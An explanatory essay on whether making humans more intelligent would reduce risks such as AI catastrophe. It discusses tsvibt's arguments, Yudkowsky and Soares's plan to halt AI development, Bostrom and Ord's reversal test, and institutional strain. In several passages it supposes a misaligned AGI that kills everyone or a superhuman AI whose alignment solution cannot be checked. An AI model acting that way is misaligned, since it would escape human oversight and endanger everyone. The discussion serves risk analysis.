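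Whether extra understanding favours the good outcome depends on how capable people already are. Suppose that a disaster takes three hard ideas and a safe success takes ten, and that researchers have the same chance of finding each idea. If that chance rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the probability of finding all three goes from 51 to 73 per cent, while the probability of finding all ten more than triples, from 11 to 35 per cent. But if the chance rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the probability of the disaster goes from about 3 to 12.5 per cent, and a safe success remains almost impossible. The argument from narrow targets is therefore much stronger if people are already close to being able to cause the disaster, as tsvibt thinks they are with AI, than if greater ability would bring the danger closer.

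Problems that allow only one attempt make foresight more valuable. If a misaligned AGI kills everyone, nobody can learn from the mistake. Designing a good system of government is a milder case, since a country cannot try out a hundred of them. People who want a large effect, good or bad, can usually fail and try again. Careful people therefore depend more on working things out in advance, which is where intelligence should help most. This argument is less convincing to someone who expects weaker AI systems to fail in survivable ways and engineers to learn from those failures, since that would make AGI less of a one-attempt problem.

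A third argument is that more capable people would weaken the case for gambling on AGI, whose supporters often say it would cure diseases, extend life and make energy and housing cheap. If millions of very gifted people were already providing these things, tsvibt argues, there would be less reason to take the risk and less public excuse for it. A richer society would also have more people and money to spare for monitoring dangerous research. He points to the long trend towards better health, less war and more generous welfare as a sign that prosperity makes societies behave better.

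This seems to be the weakest part of his case. A commenter in *New cause area* objected that companies are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to arrive sooner than human geniuses and to be cheaper and easier to control, not because they fear a shortage of clever people. Another commenter doubted that society would give up AGI even if enhancement showed that nobody needed it, and tsvibt replied that he was quite uncertain about this. Investment patterns are not encouraging either. Mother Jones reports that Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen, Brian Armstrong and Vitalik Buterin have all backed genetic optimisation companies and are all heavily invested in AI too. This is not a direct test, because embryo companies do not yet provide any abundance. But the countries leading the race to AGI are already among the richest that have ever existed.

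tsvibt's fourth argument is that widely shared ability strengthens the majority. Most people, he thinks, do not want anyone to build dangerous AI, and societies usually restrain a reckless few by law or disapproval. If only a small group had access to a powerful enhancement, that group might escape those restraints. If everyone had it, the majority would become better at enforcing them. But this depends on access, and at present a round of embryo selection costs thousands of dollars. It would also take a long time. Even if parents enhanced every child born from now on, enhanced people would not be a majority of adults for more than forty years.

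He also thinks more intelligent AI developers might be safer, because they would grasp the danger more vividly. In the same way, someone who understands infection will pull away from a used needle even though the virus is invisible. But he accepts that very intelligent people can still talk themselves into false beliefs.

### Enhancing people while AI development stops

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where tsvibt worked, and Nate Soares have made enhancement part of a larger plan. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that governments first shut down the development of frontier AI. Researchers with greatly enhanced intelligence would then spend years or decades on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the aims people want it to have.

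Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement to make researchers better judges of their own ideas, whereas Homer-Dixon had in mind a larger number of ideas. They compare present AI researchers to alchemists, who could not distinguish feeling that they had discovered how to make gold from actually knowing how. People can usually recover from such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect them to recover from mistakes about superintelligence. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might even expect an idea to work only when it really would.

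Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced people to AIs as researchers because people come "pre-aligned". Enhanced humans would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, so others could understand them and would have less reason to fear their motives. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power. They think the risk is manageable if its members are visibly altruistic to begin with, if their intelligence increases slowly, and if they work in a well-designed institution.

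The plan does not involve people competing with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no, and compare the attempt to building cyborg horses in 1908 to race the Model T. Brain implants would not help much, because screens already deliver information to the brain quickly and nobody knows how to load skills or understanding directly.

In this plan, enhancement lowers the danger from AI only after governments have stopped the race. Yudkowsky and Soares describe enhancement as one promising option among several and call its prospects very uncertain. They stress that people who dislike enhancement can still support a shutdown.

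### Whether ideas are what is missing

A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* objected that intelligence adds surprisingly little to strategic competence, meaning roughly the ability to see which problems matter and what to do about them. The reader estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and said that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago one could say that they had never thought about it, but that no longer explains their inaction. If strategic competence is what humanity lacks most, more intelligence would leave that shortage in place and might create harder strategic problems.

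The figure of 11 million is too high. It assumes that the whole world has an average IQ of 100, but as tsvibt pointed out, that average is calibrated to rich, healthy countries. Corrected estimates in the same discussion ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million, depending on some unreliable national data. The objection would still hold if the number were 1 million.

A larger weakness is that someone who ignores AI risk may not be making a mistake. Some very intelligent people have considered the arguments and rejected them, and others lack the job or training to help. It would be more useful to compare the share of very intelligent people who work on the problem with the share of everyone else who does. If one in ten thousand very intelligent people works on it, but only one in a million of the rest, then intelligence matters a great deal even though almost nobody in either group does.

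tsvibt accepts part of the objection. He puts strategic competence in a group with wisdom, philosophical ability and the ability to organise large numbers of people. These seem to require high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has properly identified. Intelligence can sometimes make up for a lack of the other traits, but only at a poor rate. Raising intelligence would still help, he thinks, because people who happened to have the other traits could then achieve much more.

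A rough calculation partly supports him. Suppose good strategists need both an IQ above 145 and an unrelated quality found in one person in a thousand. At present, about one person in 740,000 would have both. If everyone gained 30 IQ points and the other quality stayed as rare, about one in 6,300 would have both, more than a hundred times as many. But the number of people with IQs above 145 who lack the other quality would grow by the same factor. They would still outnumber the good strategists by 999 to 1, and they would work on dangerous projects as well as useful ones.

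*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, another forum essay, argues that power comes mostly from having the trust and authority to get many people to work together, and much less from clever scheming. It adds that average IQ is more closely tied to a country's success than individual IQ is to a person's income, and attributes this to the ways intelligent people benefit those around them. If that explanation is right, raising ability broadly would help with coordination more than producing a few geniuses would. But success could also raise average IQ, since successful countries feed and teach their children better.

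### Whether the children would grow up in time

The simplest objection is that enhancement may take too long to help. A commenter in *New cause area* calculated that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for at least 20 to 25 years, by which time AGI might already exist. tsvibt estimated 15 to 20 years instead, noting that von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at about 20.

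Both figures count from the birth of a child whom nobody can yet produce. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt suggested that a programme costing between $200 million and $1 billion might develop a strong genetic method in 5 to 10 years. Adding his 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up gives a date between about 2046 and 2056, and he expects few parents to use the method at first. Another commenter guessed that it would take about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone tried for gains of 20 or 30 points.

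tsvibt replies that even a late solution is worth bringing forward. Suppose that an AI catastrophe has the same chance of happening every year, and that enhancement would end the danger when it arrived. Bringing it forward from year 50 to year 40 saves humanity in those cases where the catastrophe would have come between the two dates. If the yearly chance is *h*, the gain is:

*gain = (1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰*

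The gain is about 5 percentage points with a yearly chance of 5 per cent, about 1 point with 10 per cent, and about a hundredth of a point with 20 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because they apply only if enhancement is certain to work once it arrives. If it had a one in ten chance of working, the gains would be a tenth as large.

The timing objection therefore makes the value of enhancement depend heavily on how soon AGI comes, but it does not refute the case. tsvibt did not expect AGI very soon. Mother Jones reports that he put the odds of it turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20 per cent. People who expect AGI within a few years have little reason to work on enhancement unless they also expect a long halt in AI development, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares put the halt first. The delay matters less for other problems, since a cancer treatment that arrives in 2060 will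 still be worth having, even though it will come too late for many people.

### AI as a rival source of ideas

By late 2026, AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the kinds of problem for which an enhanced generation might have seemed most useful. Using AI doesn't require waiting twenty years for children to grow up, and many copies of a system can run at once. If AI can supply the missing ideas sooner and in larger numbers, the case for enhancing people to supply them becomes much weaker.

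Advocates answer that these systems are the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that an AI able to solve alignment when the best human researchers cannot would have to be capable enough to be dangerous already. They add that people would have no way to check whether its solution was safe.

Their point about checking explains why AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to alignment. A computer can verify a proof line by line, even if nobody trusts the system that wrote it, and a trial can show whether a drug works. But there is no comparable test of whether an AI much more intelligent than its makers will remain safe. People have less need for enhanced humans when they can easily check an AI's answers. On this reasoning, AI has removed much of the need for enhancement in mathematics and may do the same in parts of medicine, while the need remains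 in alignment.

Giving up advanced AI would also mean waiting longer for its benefits. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity can still have those benefits later if it takes the time to build AI properly. But people who die in the meantime of diseases that AI could have cured would never receive them, so whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

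The commenter who raised the timing objection suggested a middle course, which is to build a safe AI first and then use it to develop enhancement faster and more safely. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept carefully targeted AI for biotechnology. The two sides disagree about whether present-day researchers, with the help of existing AI, can make a superintelligent system safe. If they cannot, enhancement may be one of the few ways forward. Otherwise, it is not needed to prevent a catastrophe, though it may still be worth having.

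### Where the argument works best

Homer-Dixon divided the supply of ingenuity into two stages: thinking of a solution and putting it into practice across a society. The argument for more capable people is strongest when the first stage is the hard one. This is true of theoretical problems, such as AI alignment or an unexplained result in physics, where a single insight can solve the problem and anyone can then use it. It is largely true of cures as well, because although a new treatment needs years of trials, someone has to think of it before the trials can begin.

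Treaties pose a different problem. Ten countries that share a fishing ground may all know that a quota would save the fish, but lack trust and someone with the power to punish cheating. Cleverer people can still help, for instance by finding a cheaper way to count each country's catch, but enforcement depends more on money, staff and political will. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt similarly notes that persuading officials to regulate AI may take patient explanation more than new ideas, and that officials already alive would get little or no enhancement.

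This is a difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. Enhanced researchers would work on alignment, where extra ability should help most, but the plan begins with a worldwide halt to AI development that might have to last for decades. People with ordinary abilities would have to negotiate and enforce that halt.

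## The reversal test and its limits for large changes

tsvibt's question about why the present level of human intelligence should happen to be the safest one comes from an older argument in philosophy. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that much of the opposition to enhancement was a preference for things as they are, and proposed a way to check. They assumed a safe and affordable method of raising intelligence and considered only whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance, leaving rights and duties aside. Their test is a strong reply to objections to small changes, but a much weaker reply to objections to radical enhancement.

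### A preference for things as they are

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps the existing state of affairs. One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers from *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* by Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991). The customers fell into two groups, one with much more reliable power than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the service it already had.

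Among customers with reliable power, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable power, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service, and 5.8 per cent wanted the reliable one. So each service was about ten times as popular with people who already had it as with people who didn't. If the two groups had similar tastes and judged the options on their merits, they should have made much the same choices.

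Bias is not the only possible explanation, because a household that has lived with frequent power cuts may own a gas stove and a generator, which make better service less valuable to it. Bostrom and Ord accept that any single study allows other readings, but they say that further experiments have ruled many of them out. In one by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, people imagined that they had inherited money to invest, so they had not arranged their lives around any of the investments. An investment still became much more popular when the researchers described it as the one that already held much of the money, even though switching would cost almost nothing.

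Much of the dispute over enhancement depends on whether a society attached to its present level of ability is more like the imaginary investor or the household with the generator.

### How the test works

Suppose someone thinks raising average intelligence would make society worse. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether lowering it would also make society worse. Most critics of enhancement think it would, which commits them to saying that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. They then need to explain why. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, though the reversal test does not prove them wrong.

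The reasoning can be shown on a graph, with average intelligence on the horizontal axis and how good the consequences are for society on the vertical axis. The line rises and falls. A small change in either direction makes things worse only at a peak, or local optimum. Everywhere else, a small change in at least one direction makes things better. Peaks take up very little of the line, so it would be a coincidence if the present average, which nobody chose, were exactly at one.

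The test works against the claim that extra intelligence would be pointless if everyone had it. The bioethicist Søren Holm asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everybody could go there, and Kean Birch argued that if all parents selected more intelligent children, no child would gain an advantage over the others. By the same reasoning, a loss of intelligence that everyone shared would do no harm, since nobody would fall behind. Hardly anyone believes that, because intelligence helps people cure diseases and repair bridges as well as compete for university places.

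Some critics of enhancement pass the reversal test. Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement partly because he values openness to what people have not chosen, and he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children. He would welcome a reduction in that influence, so the test gives no reason to suspect him of bias. The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, nearly applied the test to its own position. After listing its worries about longer lives, it wrote that it did not consider the present average lifespan ideal and would not favour shortening it. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject.

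The reversal test is harder to apply to inequality. If only the rich could afford an enhancement, one could ask whether society would be better off if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead. Anyone who says no has to explain why the present ability of the rich is just right. But for a person of average welfare, a change in either direction increases inequality. Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that equality is at a local optimum in that case, so an egalitarian has a good answer for ordinary people, though not for the rich.

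### Four reasons for keeping the present level

Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of reason a critic could give and argue that none succeeds against a safe increase in intelligence.

A critic might say that evolution has already found the best value for a trait. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, because natural selection would have removed ratios that worked badly. But the argument works only if the trait does the same job now as it did in the Stone Age and has the same drawbacks. Evolution must also have had time to find the best value, and whatever helped people to reproduce must be what makes their lives go well. Bostrom and Ord think the heart may meet these conditions but intelligence does not. People now need to read, calculate and concentrate on abstract material for hours, none of which mattered on the savannah.

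Transition costs are a reason to keep the status quo even when an alternative would be better. The United States, for example, might be right not to switch to the metric system, even though few people doubt that it is superior. More intelligent children might need new school curricula, harder games and more preschool places, and their parents might struggle to keep up with them. Bostrom and Ord reply that a society would go through the transition only once but would benefit permanently. Schools already rewrite their curricula often for trivial reasons, and many bright children have less bright parents.

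That reply assumes the damage ends when the transition does. Suppose enhancement costs 20 billion to introduce and brings benefits worth 1 billion a year, so that it pays for itself in twenty years. If the transition also carries a 5 per cent chance of permanently destroying an institution worth 30 billion a year, the expected loss is 1.5 billion a year, which is more than the benefit. A large change is more likely than a small one to do such permanent damage.

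The argument from risk is that the possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that unexpected results can be good as well as bad, and that more intelligent people might protect themselves better against dangers such as pandemics. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern level. The tribe could not have foreseen medicine, let alone literature or humour. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, objects that the enhanced tribe would probably live longer but that there is no good reason to think it would be happier, since people in simpler societies seem at least as happy as people in industrial ones.

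The last reason comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that people should benefit those who exist or will exist anyway, and have no general duty to create others with better lives. On this view, it may not matter that enhanced children would live better than the children who would have been born instead. Bostrom and Ord point out that almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to select embryos with severe intellectual disabilities. Whatever explains that judgement may also count in favour of selecting for higher intelligence. People already alive would benefit too, for example from a younger generation better able to find cures and to support them in old age.

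Nobody thinks an adult should eat lead paint to become a little less intelligent, so a critic of enhancing existing adults has to explain why becoming a little more intelligent would be no improvement. Bostrom and Ord find very large changes harder to judge, because such changes might turn someone into a different person. They compare this to growing up, which changes people profoundly without being bad for them. But parents know roughly what sort of adult a child will become, whereas nobody knows what a radically enhanced person would be like.

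### The poisoned water supply

Status quo bias could also affect how people weigh transition costs and risks against benefits. Bostrom and Ord therefore offer a second version, the double reversal test, in the form of a story. A chemical gets into the water supply, nobody can remove it, and it will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the loss. Surely people should use it. Many years later, the chemical starts to disappear. Since the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then poison the water to stay as they are.

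Suppose the average was 100 before the accident. The poison would lower it to 95, the therapy keeps it at 100, and the end of the poisoning raises it to 105. Bostrom and Ord expect people to accept the therapy and to find the idea of fresh poison absurd. Anyone who refuses the poison seems to think that moving from 100 to 105 is worthwhile, even after allowing for the drawbacks and risks. The same move should then be worthwhile for a society that has never been poisoned.

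The story separates two meanings of "the status quo", the present level of a trait and whatever happens if nobody interferes. These usually coincide, but once the water begins to clear, people can keep the present level only by interfering. If they then stop preferring a level of 100, their preference was probably never based on the merits of that level.

People might also refuse the poison because they think it wrong to damage brains deliberately. Bostrom and Ord accept that acting and allowing may differ morally, but deny that the two cases differ much in their consequences. It is hard to be sure that someone is reacting only to the consequences in the story. The poisoned society also knows more about the therapy. By the time the water clears, its people have lived with the therapy for years and learned about its side effects, whereas a society that was never poisoned would have to start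 without that knowledge. This difference disappears only if everyone is certain from the beginning that the therapy is safe.

The story's single overall verdict is also of limited practical use. For many enhancements, a government would need to compare transition costs with benefits, and the story does not show how large those costs are, who would bear them or whether a slower introduction would reduce them. Christian Weidemann criticised the double reversal test in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009), and by 2016 no philosopher seemed to have applied it in print.

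Bostrom and Ord themselves give an example of a change whose costs outweigh its benefits, a treatment that would make everyone four inches taller. The best height depends partly on what people have already built, and clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height. Extra height has no obvious benefit to offset the expense of replacing them. If some natural factor threatened to make everyone shorter, it might be sensible to take growth hormone, and to stop if the factor later went away. People would then have good reason to reverse the first intervention, so the double reversal test does not favour a taller population.

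### Why evolution has not already made the change

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) respond more fully to the claim that nature knows best in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They compare evolution to a great engineer whose work people barely understand, and suggest asking of any proposed enhancement why, if it would be such an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge and accept three kinds of answer.

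Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and around 60 per cent in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy could have been fatal. A larger head also made birth more dangerous. People in rich countries now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections, so a treatment that slightly increased brain growth might be beneficial today, even though natural selection would once have eliminated a mutation with the same effect.

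Another possible answer is that evolution favours traits that leave the most surviving descendants, while people also want other things. Contraception is the plainest example. Bostrom and Sandberg also imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Compassionate people in the distant past might have spared enemies who later attacked them, or given more help than they received. This would explain why people did not evolve to be kinder, but it is no reason to think that more kindness would be bad for society now. It does suggest that the drug could be dangerous if only one side in a conflict took it.

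Finally, evolution may have been unable to make the change. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that people might be better off without an appendix. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so natural selection could not shrink it gradually. A surgeon can remove it in one operation. Evolution can also be too slow. By their figures, a recessive mutation that increases reproductive success by 0.1 per cent would take about 230,000 years to spread from one in ten thousand people to half the population. The ability of adults to digest milk has been spreading for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, and many people still lack it, though they can get the same benefit from a pill.

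If none of the three answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg think the enhancement will probably fail or backfire. If nobody knows why the trait is as it is, they advise great caution unless there is other good evidence, such as long experience with the treatment. For example, sleep does more than save energy, and scientists do not fully understand what else it does, so a drug that reduced the need for it might do hidden harm. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) compare this caution to G. K. Chesterton's advice that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out what it is for before clearing it away.

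This method gives more support to adjustments than to radical enhancement. Bostrom and Sandberg say that fitting new wheels to a car is much easier than designing one. A moderate increase in brain growth is like fitting new wheels, while pushing hundreds of genetic variants in the same direction is closer to designing a new car. The method also concerns the human body, so knowing why evolution kept brains small does not show how a modern state would cope with citizens who had much better brains.

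### Reasons that the test leaves out

Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord should describe the reversal test and the burden of proof more carefully, that they overlooked a way critics can meet that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. He also distinguishes the harm that successful enhancement might do from the harm that a failed attempt might do, and says he knows of no critic who has done so explicitly. The reversal test concerns only successful enhancement because it assumes that the method works, so parents who fear that heavy editing would injure their child do not need a theory of the best level of intelligence.

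Nebel (2015) offers a different defence of the status quo in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, arguing that a preference for what exists can be fully rational. He does not mean that existing is a merit in itself. In one of his examples, a genie offers to switch British traffic to the right at no cost and with no accidents. Many people would say Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left just because it is the present arrangement.

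Nebel draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even if they could replace them with something as good or better. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to wish the first children had lived, however fine the new ones are. Cohen's principle extends some of this attitude to works of art, institutions and ways of life.

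Someone who accepts the principle can oppose both an increase and a decrease in intelligence, because either might destroy a way of life that people have reason to value. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of enhancement could still outweigh the loss. The principle also seems to give little reason to oppose small changes, since no culture would disappear if everyone gained one IQ point. It gives more reason to oppose a change so large that people could no longer take part in their old practices or see any point in them. Even then, it applies only to what is valuable, so it gives no reason to keep the disease and poverty that enhancement might help to end.

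Joel Janhonen goes further and defends the bias itself, suggesting in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) that such inclinations probably still have some adaptive value. That may be true, but a general wariness of change would also have counted against vaccination and sewers, so it does not help people decide which changes to refuse.

The reversal test also considers one trait at a time, as though the others would stay the same. But Bostrom and colleagues themselves mention that better abstract reasoning might leave less of the brain's cortex for smell, movement or navigation. The value of a trait can also depend on other traits. For example, intelligence may do more good in patient people than in reckless ones, so a critic might reject more intelligence alone but welcome it together with more patience.

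Alfred Nordmann, in *If and Then* (2007), accused Bostrom and Ord of not taking seriously approaches to ethics that rest on neither consequences nor duties, such as virtue ethics, which starts from good character. He also compared the demand that critics justify themselves to the tactics of creationists, who treat the lack of absolute proof for evolution as a point in favour of their own view. Clarke rejects the comparison because creationists avoid an overwhelming body of evidence, and there is no similar body of evidence against enhancement for Bostrom and Ord to avoid.

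### Why large changes are different

Bostrom and Ord's most important concession, made in a footnote, is that the test tends to be less conclusive when a proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. On the graph, a person standing on a slope can climb by taking a short step in the right direction, but a long enough leap in the same direction could carry them over the hilltop and into the valley beyond.

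Suppose society would do best with an average IQ of 110, measured on today's scale, and would do worse the further the average moved from that figure in either direction. A critic who opposed both a rise and a fall of 5 points from the present 100 would be mistaken, because 105 is better than 100. But 70 and 130 are both further from 110 than 100 is. A critic could therefore oppose both a rise and a fall of 30 points, the size of change that tsvibt calls strong amplification, without believing that the present level is best, and so would not have to explain why it happened to be.

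The local optimum for intelligence may also lie near the present level because people with roughly today's abilities set up the schools, laws and jobs that exist, and fitted them to one another. Bostrom and Ord accept that this kind of fit can make the present level of height the best one nearby. Intelligence differs because it has large and obvious benefits, so a small increase could easily be worth some inconvenience, though a large and sudden one might not be.

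A simple model shows how much depends on speed. Let *a* be the number of points by which average ability has risen, and *s* the rise to which society has already adjusted. Suppose that each point of ability is worth one unit, and that the cost of a mismatch grows faster as the gap widens:

*value = a − (a − s)²/20*

Before society has adjusted, *s* is zero. A rise of 10 points is then worth 5 units, a rise of 20 is worth nothing, and a rise of 30 does 15 units of harm. Once society has fully adjusted, a rise of 30 is worth 30 units. If ability rose by 10 points at a time, with a pause for adjustment after each step, society could reach that level without ever becoming worse off. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how steeply the real harms would increase. The model also assumes that society can adjust, which is harder to believe if a change damages the institutions needed for adjustment.

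Bostrom and Ord have a reply for anyone who accepts small increases in intelligence but rejects large ones. They imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery, until average intelligence is far above today's. They ask at what point people should leave the damage untreated, or keep the poison in the water. It is hard to name one, and this is a good argument that high intelligence is not bad in itself. But many years pass between each poisoning and the recovery from it, so the series describes a gradual rise. If a single huge poisoning were about to end overnight and raise the average from 100 to 130, it would not be absurd to want to slow the recovery.

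### Judging the result by changed standards

Another difficulty would remain even if society adjusted perfectly. The height of the hills on the graph depends on some standard of what counts as good, and Blackford argues that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judged it. A country might adopt a policy whose results its citizens would have rejected had they foreseen them. If the policy also changed the citizens' values, they might end up pleased with it, but their approval would not show that the decision was right by the values of the people who made it.

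The same doubt applies to the *Australopithecus* tribe. Modern humans are sure that the gain in intelligence was worth having, partly because it gave them literature and music, but they are products of that change and value what it enabled them to enjoy.

People often make choices that will change their values, such as having children or training as doctors. Blackford thinks they can make these choices because they can watch parents and doctors and get a rough idea of what to expect. Nobody has yet been radically enhanced, so there is no one to watch. He compares choosing radical enhancement to setting off on an adventure without knowing what one hopes to become. A whole society would be in the same position, with the added worry that a great deal might change in a short time.

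Blackford does not conclude that people should protect their present values from all change. He points out that if earlier generations could have foreseen the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of old justifications for war. He thinks people have little choice but to decide by the values they have now, which usually include some openness to new ones. He therefore favours small steps, with chances to take stock along the way. He adds that enhancement should at least not weaken the sympathy people feel for one another, on which their social bonds depend.

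Each decision is easier to judge when change comes in small steps, and the reversal test is most useful there. But each generation would judge the next step by values that the previous step had already altered, so a society could welcome every change and still arrive at a way of life that the first generation would have refused. Blackford can accept this possibility because he doubts that people value keeping all their present values. Agar fears losing much of what people now care about, so he sees it as a reason to stop while the changes are still moderate.

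## How more capable people could strain laws, markets and politics

The reversal test does not settle whether a large rise in ability would be good, so critics can still argue that it might damage arrangements people rely on. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists many such dangers. In it, tsvibt collected every reason he could think of why amplifying intelligence might make an AI catastrophe more likely. He considers many of them false or badly weighted, though some give him real pause. He also assumes that everyone can get the enhancement, so his list covers dangers that would remain even if access were fair. Most of his examples concern AI research, but much of the reasoning applies to other dangerous technologies.

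### When hazards grow faster than the law

Extra intelligence speeds up work most where progress waits on difficult ideas, and less where it waits on money, routine work or other people's consent. Suppose thinking takes four-fifths of the time in a research project and one-fifth of the time in passing a law. If everyone thought 30 per cent faster, research would speed up by about 23 per cent and lawmaking by about 5 per cent.

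tsvibt gives several reasons to expect regulation to lag. Legislators need time to take in a danger and then to negotiate, and other business distracts them. Companies with money at stake lobby against new rules, and added ability might help them more than it helps the people arguing for restraint. Values may change more slowly still, since people have to work out what they care about and notice where their own conduct contradicts it. Talking an opponent through that process takes skills that IQ tests hardly measure.

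Hazards can pile up if enhancement speeds up new technology even slightly more than it speeds up government. For example, new technology might create ten hazards a year while governments deal with ten. If enhancement raises the number of new hazards by 30 per cent and the number governments deal with by 10 per cent, thirteen hazards appear each year and governments deal with eleven, leaving a backlog of twenty after a decade. If the gains are swapped, eleven hazards appear each year and governments can deal with thirteen, so they could clear a backlog of twenty in ten years.

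Even speeding up AGI and safety research equally does not help if safety research is already behind. Suppose that researchers need 30 years to build AGI and 40 to learn how to make it safe. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would build AGI in 15 years but not know how to make it safe until year 20.

tsvibt also thinks that control could fail abruptly, which he calls regulatory escape. He compares it to tax evasion and media piracy. A tax office that can investigate 100 schemes a year will deter most people if there are only 90. If there are 130, some succeed, other taxpayers hear about them, and the number rises again.

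In AI, he worries most about theoretical research. Large training runs need chips, power and buildings, which inspectors can find, but theorists need little more than ordinary computers and people to talk to. Their work also depends more on new ideas, so enhancement would probably speed it up more. The type of ability matters too, because many fairly clever people can work at once on making AI more capable, where there are many experiments to run and the results combine easily. Alignment depends more on a few exceptional people who understand all the known obstacles. A method that produced many more good engineers but few exceptional theorists could therefore make matters worse.

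The backlog could grow without a radical change, since gains of 3 and 1 per cent would still add a hazard to it every five years. But the argument depends on which rate rises more, and nobody has measured that. Dealing with hazards often takes ideas too, such as a cheaper way to detect a new virus. In the example, governments would need 18 per cent more capacity to keep up. A society that enhancement had made richer could pay for more inspectors and laboratories, but it would find it harder to give legislators more time to decide.

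### People the rules were not made for

Courts, schools and tax offices work partly because the people who run them can understand the people they deal with. tsvibt lists ways this could fail if many people were far more intelligent than those institutions are used to. Officials might not notice when such people were lying or mistaken, and teachers might not know how to pass on values to them. These people might also find punishments easy to avoid, or conclude that society was too badly run to deserve their patience.

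The first enhanced people might be hard to restrain for other reasons. If most countries disapprove of enhancement, its early users will tend to be parents or governments who ignore disapproval, and they may raise enhanced children to ignore it too. Enhanced people may also turn against society if the public persecutes them. A large first generation might form a close community whose members share the same mistakes and persuade outsiders to trust the community too much.

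The forum essay *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* gives a more hopeful picture. Enhanced people would grow up in ordinary families in many countries and join existing universities, firms and courts, so they would have reason to keep those institutions going. They would also need the same laws as everyone else. For example, a rule that stopped swindlers from taking property from a genius's parents would also protect the Amish. One commenter could accept 1 per cent of enhanced people being psychopaths, because the other enhanced people could deal with them.

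That reply assumes that some enhanced people hold positions of authority. Lawyers often start work at about 25, while judges on the highest courts are commonly over 50. For 25 years or more, enhanced lawyers would be arguing before unenhanced judges. Courts could narrow the gap by promoting people earlier or hiring enhanced clerks.

A small gain in intelligence would hardly strain institutions, since judges already hear lawyers who are cleverer than they are. The strain would become dangerous if individuals went well beyond the present human range, or if very able people became so common that institutions could no longer treat them as exceptions.

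### Ability without wisdom

tsvibt thinks it would be disastrous if a three-year-old suddenly gained an adult's strength, but that the child would do little damage if they also gained an adult's self-control. He fears that enhancement could similarly increase a society's abilities without increasing its wisdom, because developers will raise whatever they can measure. They can measure IQ, but as a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out, no comparable test of wisdom exists.

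Comparing enhanced people to a child with strong muscles exaggerates the separation between power and judgement. Muscles do not help a child foresee an accident, whereas intelligence includes the ability to foresee consequences. Adults who became somewhat cleverer would also keep the judgement they already had. A large gain is more worrying because it could give people powers that their experience had not prepared them for.

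How a society rewards talent is a problem even if enhancement brings only small gains. According to tsvibt, present societies mostly reward quick results and give little to people who work for everyone's benefit in the distant future. Suppose a gifted graduate can earn 300,000 a year designing financial trades or 60,000 designing flood defences. Making every graduate cleverer does not change that choice. Where fraud and injustice are common, people also expect to gain less from dealing honestly, so fewer try to.

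A participant in the discussion of *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* asked whether ruthless people might end up in control. Another answered that this already happens, and that preventing it is a hard problem that needs new ideas about government, culture and journalism. A society that directs ability toward harm needs repair whether or not it enhances anyone, but this does not show that enhancement should come first. If extra ability went mostly to the best-paid work, very little of it might go toward the repair.

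### Conflict over enhancement itself

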